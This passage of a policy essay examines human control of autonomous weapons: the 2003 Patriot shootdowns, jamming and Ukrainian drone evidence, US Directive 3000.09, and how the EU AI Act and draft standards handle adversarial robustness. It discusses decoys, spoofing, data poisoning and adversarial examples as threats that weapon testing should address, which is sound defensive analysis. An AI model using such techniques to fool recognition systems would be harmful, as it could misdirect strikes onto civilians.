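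A supervisor who notices the mistake must also be able to stop the weapon. Crews on ships and bases can physically disable the supervised defences they operate. Scharre warns that a remote supervisor depends on software, so a single hack could both cause wrong strikes and block the abort command.

Limits set before launch can work even if nobody notices the manipulation. A munition with one warhead can make only one wrong strike, and a timer on an internal clock ends its flight however convincing the decoys are. Stock exchanges use a similar safeguard. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% in minutes, US regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast, whatever the cause. Investigators still disagreed years later about how far deliberate market manipulation had contributed to the crash. Limits of this kind reduce the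 damage but may not prevent the first wrong strike. A geographical limit may not even reduce the damage if the munition relies on spoofed signals to determine its position.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen, both times while people were in charge of the missiles.

On 22 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes what went wrong:

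- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were much too broad for the threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that its crew didn't know about.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second method of identification.
- The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

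The crew fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence, because the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement.

Commanders then had the batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire without a second check. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot for decades, explains in *Patriot Wars* how this precaution failed on 2 April. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order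 allowed them to fire. There was no missile, and the interceptor hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18.

Accounts differ on how much to blame the operators. A military investigation traced the F/A-18's loss to operators at two Patriot batteries, according to a December 2004 news report in the AI Incident Database. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, but Hawley thinks the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

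In both cases, a human supervisor had the authority to prevent the launch but lacked the time, information or training to recognise the machine's error. Effective supervision would have required all three. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He also doubts that training alone can solve the problem, because people are very poor at staying alert through long uneventful periods and then stepping in within a minute. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still recommended more operator involvement and control, along with new software, displays and training.

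CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* argues that common fears about military autonomy overlook the larger process in which armed forces use weapons, and that the actual risk is low. The Tornado's loss shows how much such a process can help and how easily it can break down. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had no wide picture of the airspace. The British inquiry thought a better picture would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

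Human control limited the damage, but only after days. After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and they fired no more missiles during the campaign. Scharre argues that if nobody had been able to halt the Patriots, they might have destroyed many more aircraft, since the conditions behind the Tornado's loss could easily have recurred. Senior commanders stopped the failures, and they had more time and information than the operators at the consoles.

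Neither shootdown involved enemy manipulation. Both came from malfunctions, interference and poor design, so they are evidence about how well people supervise machines, and only indirectly about deception. Such accidents can be very rare. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot units, which created possibly millions of chances for a mistake. An enemy who knew about the broad criteria and unreliable transponders could have tried to cause the same mistake at a time of its choosing, and would have made the false track as convincing as possible. If trained crews missed accidental errors, they would probably also miss many that an enemy caused deliberately.

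### What control costs

The drawbacks of human control depend heavily on the kind of control. Work opposes any general rule that a person must approve or supervise every engagement. He gives the example of an air-dropped munition that releases 40 small "skeets" over a group of vehicles. Each skeet picks a target and attacks within seconds, so approving every attack would take 40 operators. He also warns that such a rule could push commanders towards less precise, unguided weapons that harm more civilians.

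The example is a good objection to requiring a person to approve every strike, but not to every form of human control. A person still chooses the group of vehicles, and Work himself wants legal, geographical and time limits on what follows. Scharre accepts that people may be too slow to approve each shot against a mass missile attack. He is much less convinced that militaries need autonomous weapons against people, who move so slowly on foot that waiting for approval would make little difference.

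The Patriot case shows that effective control can still weaken a defense. Hawley remarks that the Air Force's restrictions essentially took the batteries out of the fight, and that luckily no more ballistic missiles came. Jamming makes this problem worse for any arrangement that needs a communications link.

### Three objections

**The argument is too broad.** If the possibility of a misdirected strike were enough to require new controls, most modern weapons would need them. Enemies also deceive crewed aircraft and guided bombs, and people misidentify targets without any enemy help. Work cites an analysis of Afghanistan in which misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces, and people made most of those errors. Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) reported that an American F-16 crashed in December 2026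 after "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft.

Scharre answers that autonomous weapons can fail on a larger scale. They may keep firing faster than anyone can react, and because identical copies share the same flaws, a trick that works on one will probably work on the rest. This is persuasive for big fleets of reusable weapons with plenty of ammunition, but less so for a single-shot munition. Identical failures are also not unique to autonomous weapons. One false satellite signal could mislead a whole salvo of guided bombs, and the Patriot crews had all learned to trust the same software. Scharre's answer therefore supports stricter control as weapons become faster, more numerous and longer-ranged, whether or not they meet the official definition of autonomy.

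**The argument weakens as technology improves.** If engineers made weapons hard enough to deceive, manipulation would no longer be a reason to supervise them. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, identify the same weakness in the argument that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they can't distinguish civilians from combatants. Under that argument, the weapons become acceptable once people consider them capable of telling the two apart.

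A defender of the argument can reply that enemies will improve too, and the long record of defences that researchers later broke suggests that proof of robustness won't stay valid for long. This is a reason to expect the argument to last for some time, but the objection remains. If tests showed that an unsupervised weapon resisted deception better than a supervised one, the concern about manipulation would be a reason to prefer the unsupervised weapon, and anyone who still insisted on human control would need a different reason.

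**A testing requirement would address the same worry.** A government could require every weapon to pass trials against dummies, false signals and altered objects, and let commanders decide how closely to supervise it. Tests can't reveal everything, as defenders of human control will answer, but that is also true of tests on supervisors, and without testing nobody knows how often supervisors would catch a spoofed feed. Hawley reports that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in later operational tests of the Patriot, especially when events departed from the script.

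A fair comparison considers the weapon alone and the weapon with its supervisor, each under attack. The premises then support a weaker rule than the original conclusion: a weapon must either be shown to be robust in the conditions where it will operate, or be under a form of control shown to work there.

### Four possible conclusions

"Human control" could mean approval of each strike, supervision, limits on use or, if none of these is enough, prohibition of the weapon. The argument's premises support some of these options better than others.

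Human approval of each strike helps most when the operator has independent information and enough time to use it. C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases, shows that approval is possible even in fast engagements. The computer tracks the incoming rounds and marks no-fire sectors around friendly aircraft, while an operator confirms every target. Approval also helps even if the enemy fools the operator once, because the weapon can't repeat the mistake without a new decision, and by then the operator may have seen what the first strike hit.

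Supervision offers less protection, because a supervisor may intervene too late to stop the first wrong strike. The case for supervision is therefore stronger for a drone with many missiles than for a munition with one warhead.

The premises most directly support limits on use, since these don't depend on anyone noticing the attack. Even Work, who rejects compulsory supervision, describes how the US military has restricted its autonomous weapons to particular target classes, search areas and search times. But a deceived weapon could still hit anything within those limits, so the limits have to keep it away from anything it must not hit.

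The danger would justify a prohibition only if no affordable form of control could reduce it enough. That may be true of some weapons. The Pentagon developed and successfully tested LOCAAS, a small loitering weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers, but never fielded it because its leaders feared unintended engagements. Work notes that a data link could have let operators keep control, but would have added cost and vulnerabilities.

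Extending such a decision to all autonomous weapons would require a similar finding for every use, including deep-sea mines and last-ditch missile defence, and the argument from manipulation cannot provide one. Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* treats a duty to keep meaningful human control and a ban on autonomous weapons as different approaches, although some people see them as two aspects of the same approach. The argument from manipulation fits the duty better, because the duty can vary with the weapon and setting.

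### Arguments from dignity and accountability

Other arguments for human control would apply even to a weapon that no enemy could deceive. Sharkey (2018) separates objections based on technology from deontological ones, which concern duties and not just results. Many deontological objections appeal to human dignity. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* quotes a 2012 statement by Peter Asaro that we cannot accept an automated system deciding to take a human life. The ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) discusses a version by Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, who object to a robot programmed to kill people, which they contrast with machines that sometimes kill people by accident. If a dummy launcher lured a munition into a farmyard and it killed a family there, the deaths would be closer to the accidental kind.

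Accountability is a separate reason for human control. Human Rights Watch (2016) argues that fully autonomous weapons would create an accountability gap, and cites this in support of a complete ban. The concern is who would answer for a death, and it applies even if the weapon works as its designers intended.

Better engineering does little to answer these arguments, which is why Rosert and Sauer want campaigners to put dignity first. *Robots and Respect* accepts that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit, but still defends the intuition that something is ethically wrong with it. However, dignity is harder to define than a failure rate, and Sharkey notes that several philosophers have criticised the reliance on it. The dignity argument also applies less to weapons meant only for objects. A munition that targets unstaffed radars doesn't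 decide to kill anyone, but an enemy could still lure it to a radar on a civilian ship.

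## Jamming as an argument against requiring a human in the loop

Enemy interference can also be a reason to give a weapon more autonomy. If a person must approve each strike by a distant weapon, the weapon needs a working communications link at that moment, and enemies jam those links. Where jamming is effective, a weapon that can't attack without approval is useless, so its owners will either stop using it or let it choose targets on its own. People who worry mainly about jamming will therefore want to drop the approval requirement, while those who worry mainly about decoys and spoofing will want to keep it, even though the same enemy unit may do all three.

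*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 CSIS paper, calls the link between an uncrewed system and its operator a "tether" and the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share. Once electronic warfare, terrain or distance cuts the link, most fall out of the sky or drift off course. An article in War on the Rocks applies the argument to the Indo-Pacific, where US forces may have to fight without reliable communications. It places human judgment earlier, when someone authorises force before deploying the weapon.

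The jamming argument does not apply to every strike that needs human approval. A pilot in a cockpit needs no link to approve a strike, and a drone's operator may have chosen the target before the link fails. US policy also does not require a human in the loop, although even senior officers have thought it does. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on counter-drone requirements at the Pentagon, said that existing policy required a human to authorise the engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* said he was "simply wrong". The jamming argument therefore applies mainly to proposals stricter than current US policy.

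### Evidence from Ukraine

Most of the evidence concerns first-person-view (FPV) drones. The operator wears goggles that show the view from the drone's front camera, and the usual model flies into its target and explodes. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that crews typically work 10 to 15 km behind the front. It lists electronic warfare among the common designs' weaknesses, along with dust, ice, fog, cold and physical interception.

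The best-known loss figure, from 2023, is about 10,000 Ukrainian uncrewed aircraft a month. It comes from research by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, reported in Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses “at 10,000 a month”*. RUSI also found roughly one major Russian jamming system for every 10 km of front. The loss figure covers all causes and doesn't include the number of flights, so it can't give a loss rate for jamming. It is also old, and Ukraine now uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to CSIS.

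A Russian counter-drone unit told the newspaper *Izvestia* that 90% of Ukrainian FPV drones near Bakhmut failed to reach their targets, according to EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks*. The number might be about right, but it is poor evidence because the unit was describing the success of its own side's work, and the same report also attributes failures to distance and to hills that block the radio signal.

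The figures on automated guidance are more favourable to autonomy. The most widely repeated one comes from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. As Breaking Defense (2025) quotes it, drones with autonomous navigation hit their targets around 70 to 80% of the time, against 10 to 20% for drones that need constant manual control and a stable link. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, also gives about 80% with AI, but 30 to 50% without it. Guidance multiplies the success rate by 3.5 to 8 on Bondar's numbers and by 1.6 to 2.7 on Kirichenko's.

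Such a wide gap suggests that the two differ in what they measure, perhaps in the crews, sectors or definition of a hit. The figures look like battlefield estimates rather than results of a controlled trial, so units with the better drones may also have better pilots or easier targets. A convincing test would send the same crews against the same targets under the same jamming, with the guidance switched on for half the flights. Until someone publishes such a test, it seems safe to conclude that automated guidance helps a good deal, but not to rely on any particular multiple.

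Bondar attributes the improvement to navigation that works without constant steering, so even if her figures are exactly right, they don't show that removing the human raises the hit rate. Her report describes human oversight as still critical in decisions to engage, and she stressed in Nover's interview *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that "killer robots" were not yet on the Ukrainian battlefield. A drone can get much of the benefit by steering itself through the last few hundred metres to a vehicle its pilot has chosen.

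There is less evidence about drones that choose for themselves, and it is less consistent. *Defining Autonomy*, which Bondar co-wrote, states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest with a model called the V2U, but later says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, reports that both armies have worked increasingly on machine vision since at least mid-2023 but, as its title indicates, does not consider that work to have revolutionized the battlefield yet.

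Autonomy also doesn't prevent some other drone losses. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* summarises more recent RUSI research, which found that only around 10% of long-range strike drones reach their targets. These drones mostly fly programmed routes and don't need a link to a pilot, but air defences still shoot them down.

Piloted drones remain extremely dangerous despite the jamming. Kirichenko attributes 70 to 80% of battlefield casualties to drones, and another article in War on the Rocks calls a similar claim of 60 to 70% "probably broadly accurate". These figures cover all types of drone, but FPVs account for a large share in some places. ISW's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* cites a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert's estimate that FPV attacks along the roads caused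 70% of injuries around Pokrovsk in 2025. The expert relied on one unnamed medical facility.

Keeping a pilot has not made the weapon useless in Ukraine, but each hit takes more drones. At a success rate of 10 to 20%, an army needs five to ten drones per hit on average, and at 70 to 80% it needs fewer than two. According to CSIS, each FPV strike also occupies three to six people. An army with plenty of cheap drones can absorb the losses, but one that sends a few costly munitions over a long distance probably can't.

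### The American rule on lost contact

The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications failed or degraded, the weapon would not engage targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". The weapon could finish an attack on a target its operator had already chosen, but could not look for another. Senior officials could still approve weapons that fell outside this rule.

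The 2023 edition drops the sentence. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) annotated the new text but did not comment on the deletion, although he had led the working group that drafted the original. Perhaps he thought it made little difference, since other provisions have most of the same effect. A drone designed to hunt for targets on its own after losing its communications link has an autonomous mode, so the Department of Defense would still require senior review.

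The deletion does matter in one kind of case, when a jammed weapon does something its designers didn't intend. The 2012 rule required designers to prevent certain behavior during jamming, whereas the remaining definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what they intend it to do. Suppose a drone's tracker sometimes drifts onto a different vehicle after the link is lost. The drone's design would arguably have broken the 2012 rule. Under the 2023 text, the drone still counts as a semi-autonomous weapon, and its developers have only a general duty to keep such failures to an acceptable level.

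The rewrite that the White House ordered in June 2026 could restore the sentence or loosen what replaced it. Senator Ruben Gallego has asked the Pentagon how it will prevent a "compressed" revision from causing unintended harm to Americans and allies, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

### One drone, two moments of jamming

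In a hypothetical case, an FPV drone is flying at 90 km/h when its pilot sees an armoured vehicle on a track 500 metres ahead and marks it on the screen for the drone's tracker to follow. A jammer then cuts the link, but the tracker keeps the vehicle in view and the drone hits it 20 seconds later. A person chose this target, so the strike is semi-autonomous and the 2012 rule would have allowed it. But nobody could have called it off in those 20 seconds if the crew had climbed out to surrender or a bus had pulled up alongside.

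Now suppose the jamming starts three kilometres earlier, before the pilot has marked anything. The drone could turn back, come down, or circle until the link returns or the battery runs out, and no strike would happen without a person's decision. It could also search the track by itself and attack the first armoured vehicle it recognises. That might be the same vehicle, with the same result, but the software would have selected it, which makes the drone an autonomous weapon.

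The two cases can be hard to tell apart. If the marked vehicle passes behind a barn while the drone is out of contact, and a similar vehicle comes out the other side, the tracker may follow the wrong one. An enemy could arrange this with a jammer and a dummy vehicle.

A drone that searches for targets on its own whenever it loses contact has a more serious problem, because the enemy can then choose when the human loses control. The enemy can jam the link, wait for the drone to start searching, and offer it a decoy that a pilot might have recognised. Jamming is a reason to build weapons that can operate without a link, but letting them choose new targets without one makes the enemy's other tricks more effective.

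### What the replies preserve

If a drone is set to abort when it loses its link, a human still approves every strike and can call it off until the link fails. This also lets the enemy defeat the drone with a jammer. That may be tolerable when the target is a supply truck and the crew has more drones, but less so when the target is a launcher about to fire at a city. Aborting isn't entirely safe either, because an armed drone still has to come down somewhere.

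A person can choose the target before launch, or while the link still works, but gives up the power to cancel the attack later. This suits bridges, parked aircraft and fixed radars, which will still be there when the weapon arrives, though civilians may have entered the area in the meantime.

Moving targets are much harder. A vehicle travelling at 40 km/h can cover 10 km in a fifteen-minute flight, so the weapon may have to search anywhere within 10 km of the vehicle's last known position, an area of about 314 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the delay, so a five-minute flight would cut it to about 35 square kilometres. Roads and terrain narrow the search in practice, but a larger area is more likely to contain other vehicles that look the same, which makes the weapon more likely to hit one the operator didn't choose. Locking on late in the flight, as the Ukrainian drones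 do, largely avoids the problem if the link lasts until then.

Limits on where and how long an autonomous weapon may operate can be set before launch, so they need no communications link. But relying on them concedes the main point of the jamming argument, because people exercise control only in advance and nobody approves the individual strike. Scharre reads the 2023 directive, which added geographical limits to the earlier time limits, as preventing the Pentagon from fielding autonomous weapons unbounded in time and area. The limits could still be quite generous, and a geographical limit remains vulnerable to spoofing.

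**Hardened links.** Engineers can make a link harder to jam by hopping between frequencies, aiming the signal in a narrow beam or relaying it through another aircraft. Both armies in Ukraine also fly FPV drones that unreel an optical fibre behind them. The fibre carries the video and the pilot's commands, so radio jamming doesn't affect the link, and the pilot can approve, steer and abort until impact. Of the four replies, hardening the link preserves the most human control without giving up the strike.

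Fibre-optic control has drawbacks. The spool takes up weight that could have gone to explosives or batteries, the fibre can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range. It suits a crew a few kilometres behind the front but can't guide a munition across hundreds of kilometres of ocean. It also saves no labour, because each drone still needs its own pilot. Armies use it despite these drawbacks, which is decent evidence that jamming is a real problem and that they can respond to it without letting the machine select targets.

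The US directive may not cover such drones, because it excludes munitions that an operator guides manually and gives wire-guided ones as an example. It is unclear whether a fibre-optic drone counts as a munition or an armed platform, but the exclusion makes sense for a weapon that a person flies all the way to the target.

### Missile defence

Missile defence remains difficult whether or not the enemy can jam a link. A warship's crew is on board with its guns, so jamming can't cut them off, but they have too little time to judge an incoming missile. A better link wouldn't give them longer, and aborting would leave the ship undefended. The remaining option is the limits and supervision that warships already use.

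Jamming becomes a problem once the supervisor is away from the weapon. Scharre points out that the 2012 directive's exemption for supervised defences assumed that people on site could shut the weapon down by hand, and that the 2023 edition removed this condition. The Pentagon can now put a supervised defensive system on an uncrewed vessel without senior review. Yet the directive defines a supervised weapon as one that operators can stop even when it fails, and it lists jamming as one cause of failure. On a literal reading, a distant operator would need some way to stop the vessel's guns while the enemy is jamming the link.

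If a vessel's guns cease fire when they lose contact with their human supervisor, an attacker can disarm the vessel by jamming it just before launching a missile. If the guns keep firing, nobody is supervising them. Letting them fire within tight limits is probably the lesser risk when the vessel has no one aboard and is in waters closed to friendly and civilian traffic. Near a busy shipping lane or an airport, losing the vessel might be better than letting the guns fire unsupervised.

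## What makes a robustness requirement testable

Before letting a weapon fire unsupervised or search for targets near civilians, a commander needs to know how often an enemy could fool it. Policies often respond by asking for "robust" or "resilient" weapons. But if a policy doesn't specify what interference a weapon must withstand, or how often it may fail, no test result can show that the weapon falls short. A requirement is testable if a named body could use evidence to determine that a given weapon fails it.

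Five questions help to tell whether a text contains such a requirement:

1. Does it name the threat?
2. Does it set a measure and a threshold?
3. Does it name who tests?
4. Does failure block fielding?
5. Can anyone outside the programme see the evidence?

A testable robustness requirement needs to name the type of manipulation, a measure and a threshold. If a rule mentions only "interference", a project manager could satisfy it by testing the encryption on a munition's data link. The measure is what the testers count, such as the share of passes on which the munition dives at a dummy. The threshold is the highest share the ministry will accept. Without a threshold, the ministry could learn that the munition dives at dummies on 8% of passes and still have no basis for rejecting it.

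Once a requirement names a threat, a threshold and a tester, the tester can find that a weapon fails it, but the finding may have no effect. A project manager who is free to file the report and carry on probably will. Developers also tend to interpret ambiguous results in their own favour, so somebody with no stake in the programme should be able to check them. This could be an audit office or a parliamentary committee with security clearance rather than the public.

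A ministry could meet all five conditions with a fairly short order. It could tell the army's test centre to give a red team a copy of the munition's recognition software, six weeks, and the materials an enemy engineer unit would have. If the munition attacked any one of the team's dummies on more than 5% of passes, it would not enter service, and the test centre would send the results to the legislature's defence committee.

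### Testing against chance and testing against an enemy

In ordinary reliability testing, if a system completes n independent trials without an error, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n, provided n is large. If the error rate is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If a munition's seeker flies past 300 civilian lorries and never mistakes one for a launcher, the upper bound on its error rate is therefore about 1%. A single error would have raised that bound to about 1.6%. To support an error rate of one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 clean trials.

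The rule holds only for independent trials in conditions like those of actual use. Three hundred passes over the same lorry on the same sunny morning are closer to one trial than to 300, and error-free trials in a desert in June are weak evidence of how a system will perform in a forest in January. Reliability engineers can deal with both problems, because the weather doesn't react to test results. If they expect fog on a tenth of flights, they can hold a tenth of the trials in fog. An enemy, however, recreates whichever conditions cause errors.

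Suppose the testers paint 50 different patterns on decoys. Forty-nine of the patterns fool the munition's classifier 1% of the time, and one fools it 60% of the time. The average error rate is (49 × 1% + 60%) ÷ 50, or about 2.2%. With ten passes at each decoy, the testers would expect about 11 errors in 500 passes, six of them caused by the same pattern. The munition meets a 5% limit if they report only the total, but not if they report each pattern separately.

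An enemy who finds the bad pattern succeeds 60% of the time. It could find the pattern without understanding the software, by putting out all 50 decoys, noting which ones draw fire and copying those. But it may never find the pattern, and an enemy who chose patterns at random would succeed 2.2% of the time. The relevant result therefore depends on what the enemy knows and how fast it learns, so testers have to state their assumptions about the attacker, which they don't need to do in a reliability test.

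The testers may also miss the bad pattern. If one in 50 possible patterns is that bad and they test 50 at random, they will miss every bad one 36% of the time. They would need to test 149 for a 95% chance of including at least one. A red team with a copy of the software can search more efficiently, but it may still miss a trick the enemy later finds. A pass shows only that a team with particular knowledge, time and equipment failed to defeat the weapon.

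Such a result is still useful, and other industries use similar ones. A common American rating for safes, TL-30, means that the door withstood 30 minutes of attack by testers with specified tools. A safe can fail the test, and a buyer can decide whether 30 minutes is enough, even though the rating doesn't prove that the safe is unbreakable.

Such tests are expensive but probably affordable. To show with 95% confidence that a given dummy fools the munition less than 5% of the time, testers need about 60 passes without an error, so 50 dummies would take 3,000 passes. An ordinary aircraft can carry the seeker past the dummies, so the tests wouldn't use up 3,000 munitions. The same passes can also test human control. If the worst dummy fools the munition 60% of the time, and a supervisor watching the video rejects three out of four of those false matches, the combined rate falls to 15%, which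 still exceeds the 5% limit.

### The European Union's rule for civilian AI

Civilian regulators have faced a similar drafting problem. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a useful benchmark because it names attacks on machine learning in binding law. Its strictest product rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include uses listed in the act, such as biometric identification, and AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices.

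Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life cycle. It treats errors and attacks separately. One paragraph requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backups. The next requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), similarly distinguish adversarial robustness from non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns natural shifts in the data.

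The article lists the attacks and weaknesses that providers must address "where appropriate": data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. The list is fairly specific for a law, but it doesn't mention jamming, and it covers a heated dummy launcher only if "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" can include whole objects.

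Article 15 of the act sets no threshold, but it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. Article 9 partly makes up for the missing threshold by requiring providers to test against metrics and thresholds they have defined beforehand. An authority could therefore catch a provider that missed its own target, but would find it harder to show that the target was too lax. Nolte and colleagues also find shortcomings in the robustness and cybersecurity provisions, and offer their analysis to those who will write the standards and benchmarks.

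None of this applies to weapons. Article 2(3) of the act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 24*) justifies this by citing the EU treaties and the fact that public international law governs defence policy. But IHL sets no failure rates for software.

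Because of the word "exclusively", the act still applies to some military suppliers. A purpose-built munition is clearly excluded because it has no civilian buyers, but a company that sells the same high-risk recognition system to an army and a police force must comply, because policing is not an excluded purpose. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice, and that this will probably create legal uncertainty.

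Article 15 doesn't yet bind civilian providers either. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment changed other parts of Article 2 but not the military exclusion.

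Most systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply will remain exempt unless their design changes significantly, and so will new units of the same model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Basing the exemption on design changes works better for faults than for attacks, because an attacker can learn to fool a product whose design hasn't changed.

### The missing standards

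The act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, technical documents that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. The law presumes that a provider that follows a standard meets the corresponding requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, and the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The amendment gives the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research arm, had warned in 2024 that creating a standard from scratch can take a long time because it needs consensus among many stakeholders.

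Only one harmonised standard for the EU AI Act, EN 18286, is in effect so far. It gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a set of requirements for a provider's quality management system, meaning how the organisation runs its work. A provider could have excellent quality management and still sell a system that is easy to fool.

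The standard that matters most for enemy manipulation, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (May 2026), is still a draft. It supports the cybersecurity part of Article 15 and is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure is adequate. It rightly has separate clauses on adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, red-team testing and acceptance criteria. But the introduction also allows a provider to use alternative measures when a technique is not "reasonably attainable", if the provider justifies them in its technical documentation. An assessor may therefore have to judge the quality of the provider's explanation instead of a test result.

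The draft's definitions also do not clearly cover decoys. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected one. A painted patch on a real lorry might qualify, but a plywood launcher with a heater inside is a different object from a real launcher. The broader definition of "model evasion" could cover it. Public consultation on the draft closed in July, and CEN-CENELEC plan to publish the standard in January 2027, after which the Commission must review it.

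Work on robustness in the narrower sense has barely begun. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government list, listed parts of a planned "trustworthiness framework" on logging, transparency and human oversight, but none on robustness. *AI trustworthiness framework*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for the robustness part, two days after the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. Testers do have some methods, since the Luxembourg list includes a published international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks.

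The amendment also repeats a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products. If a high-risk system meets that law's essential requirements, the AI Act treats it as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements too, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. An authority could use that condition to insist on tests with adversarial inputs. If it doesn't, providers could use ordinary security paperwork in place of adversarial testing, much as can happen in a defence ministry.

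### Aviation's failure targets

Certification guidance for large airliners, unlike Article 15, sets numerical limits. A catastrophic failure, one that would usually destroy the aircraft, should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. For a hazardous failure, the next level down, the limit is about once in ten million hours.

Nobody could verify the first figure by flying, because the 3/n rule would require three billion failure-free flight hours, which would take a single aircraft more than 340,000 years. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of parts and from how the parts back each other up. For example, if each of two independent pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

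An enemy undermines that calculation because the parts no longer fail independently. An aircraft with three satellite navigation receivers is well protected against a broken receiver, but one spoofed signal could fool all three. The targets were meant only for faults. European certification rules deal with hacking in a separate provision, which asks manufacturers to assess the risks and reduce them as necessary but sets no failure rate. Regulators don't set failure rates for software errors either, relying instead on strict development procedures.

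A defence ministry therefore can't simply adopt one in a billion as its target for enemy deception. But it could copy the practice of setting stricter limits for worse outcomes, and accept less risk of deception over a town than over empty sea.

### How testable the civilian rules are

| Question | Article 15 of the AI Act | Airliner failure targets |
|---|---|---|
| Names the threat? | Yes for attacks on models, unclear for decoys, not for jamming | Faults only, no enemy |
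| Measure and threshold? | "Appropriate level"; the provider chooses the threshold | Yes, per flight hour and by severity |
| Names who tests? | Usually the provider; an outside assessor in some cases | The manufacturer, under a regulator's supervision |
| Failure blocks use? | Yes, once the rules apply | Yes, through refusal of certification |
| Outsiders see the evidence? | Authorities can; buyers see declared levels | The regulator can |

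At present, Article 15 is only partly testable. An authority could find that a provider had ignored data poisoning and order the product off the market. It would struggle to find that a system's resistance to adversarial examples was too low, because neither the law nor a finished standard sets a minimum. Among the act's listed uses, outside assessors currently have a role only for biometric systems. For regulated products, the amendment makes clear that the manufacturer can sometimes rely on harmonised standards instead of an outside assessor.

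In late November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the European Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If outsiders find it hard to follow the drafting of civilian standards, they will presumably find it harder to follow the drafting of military ones.

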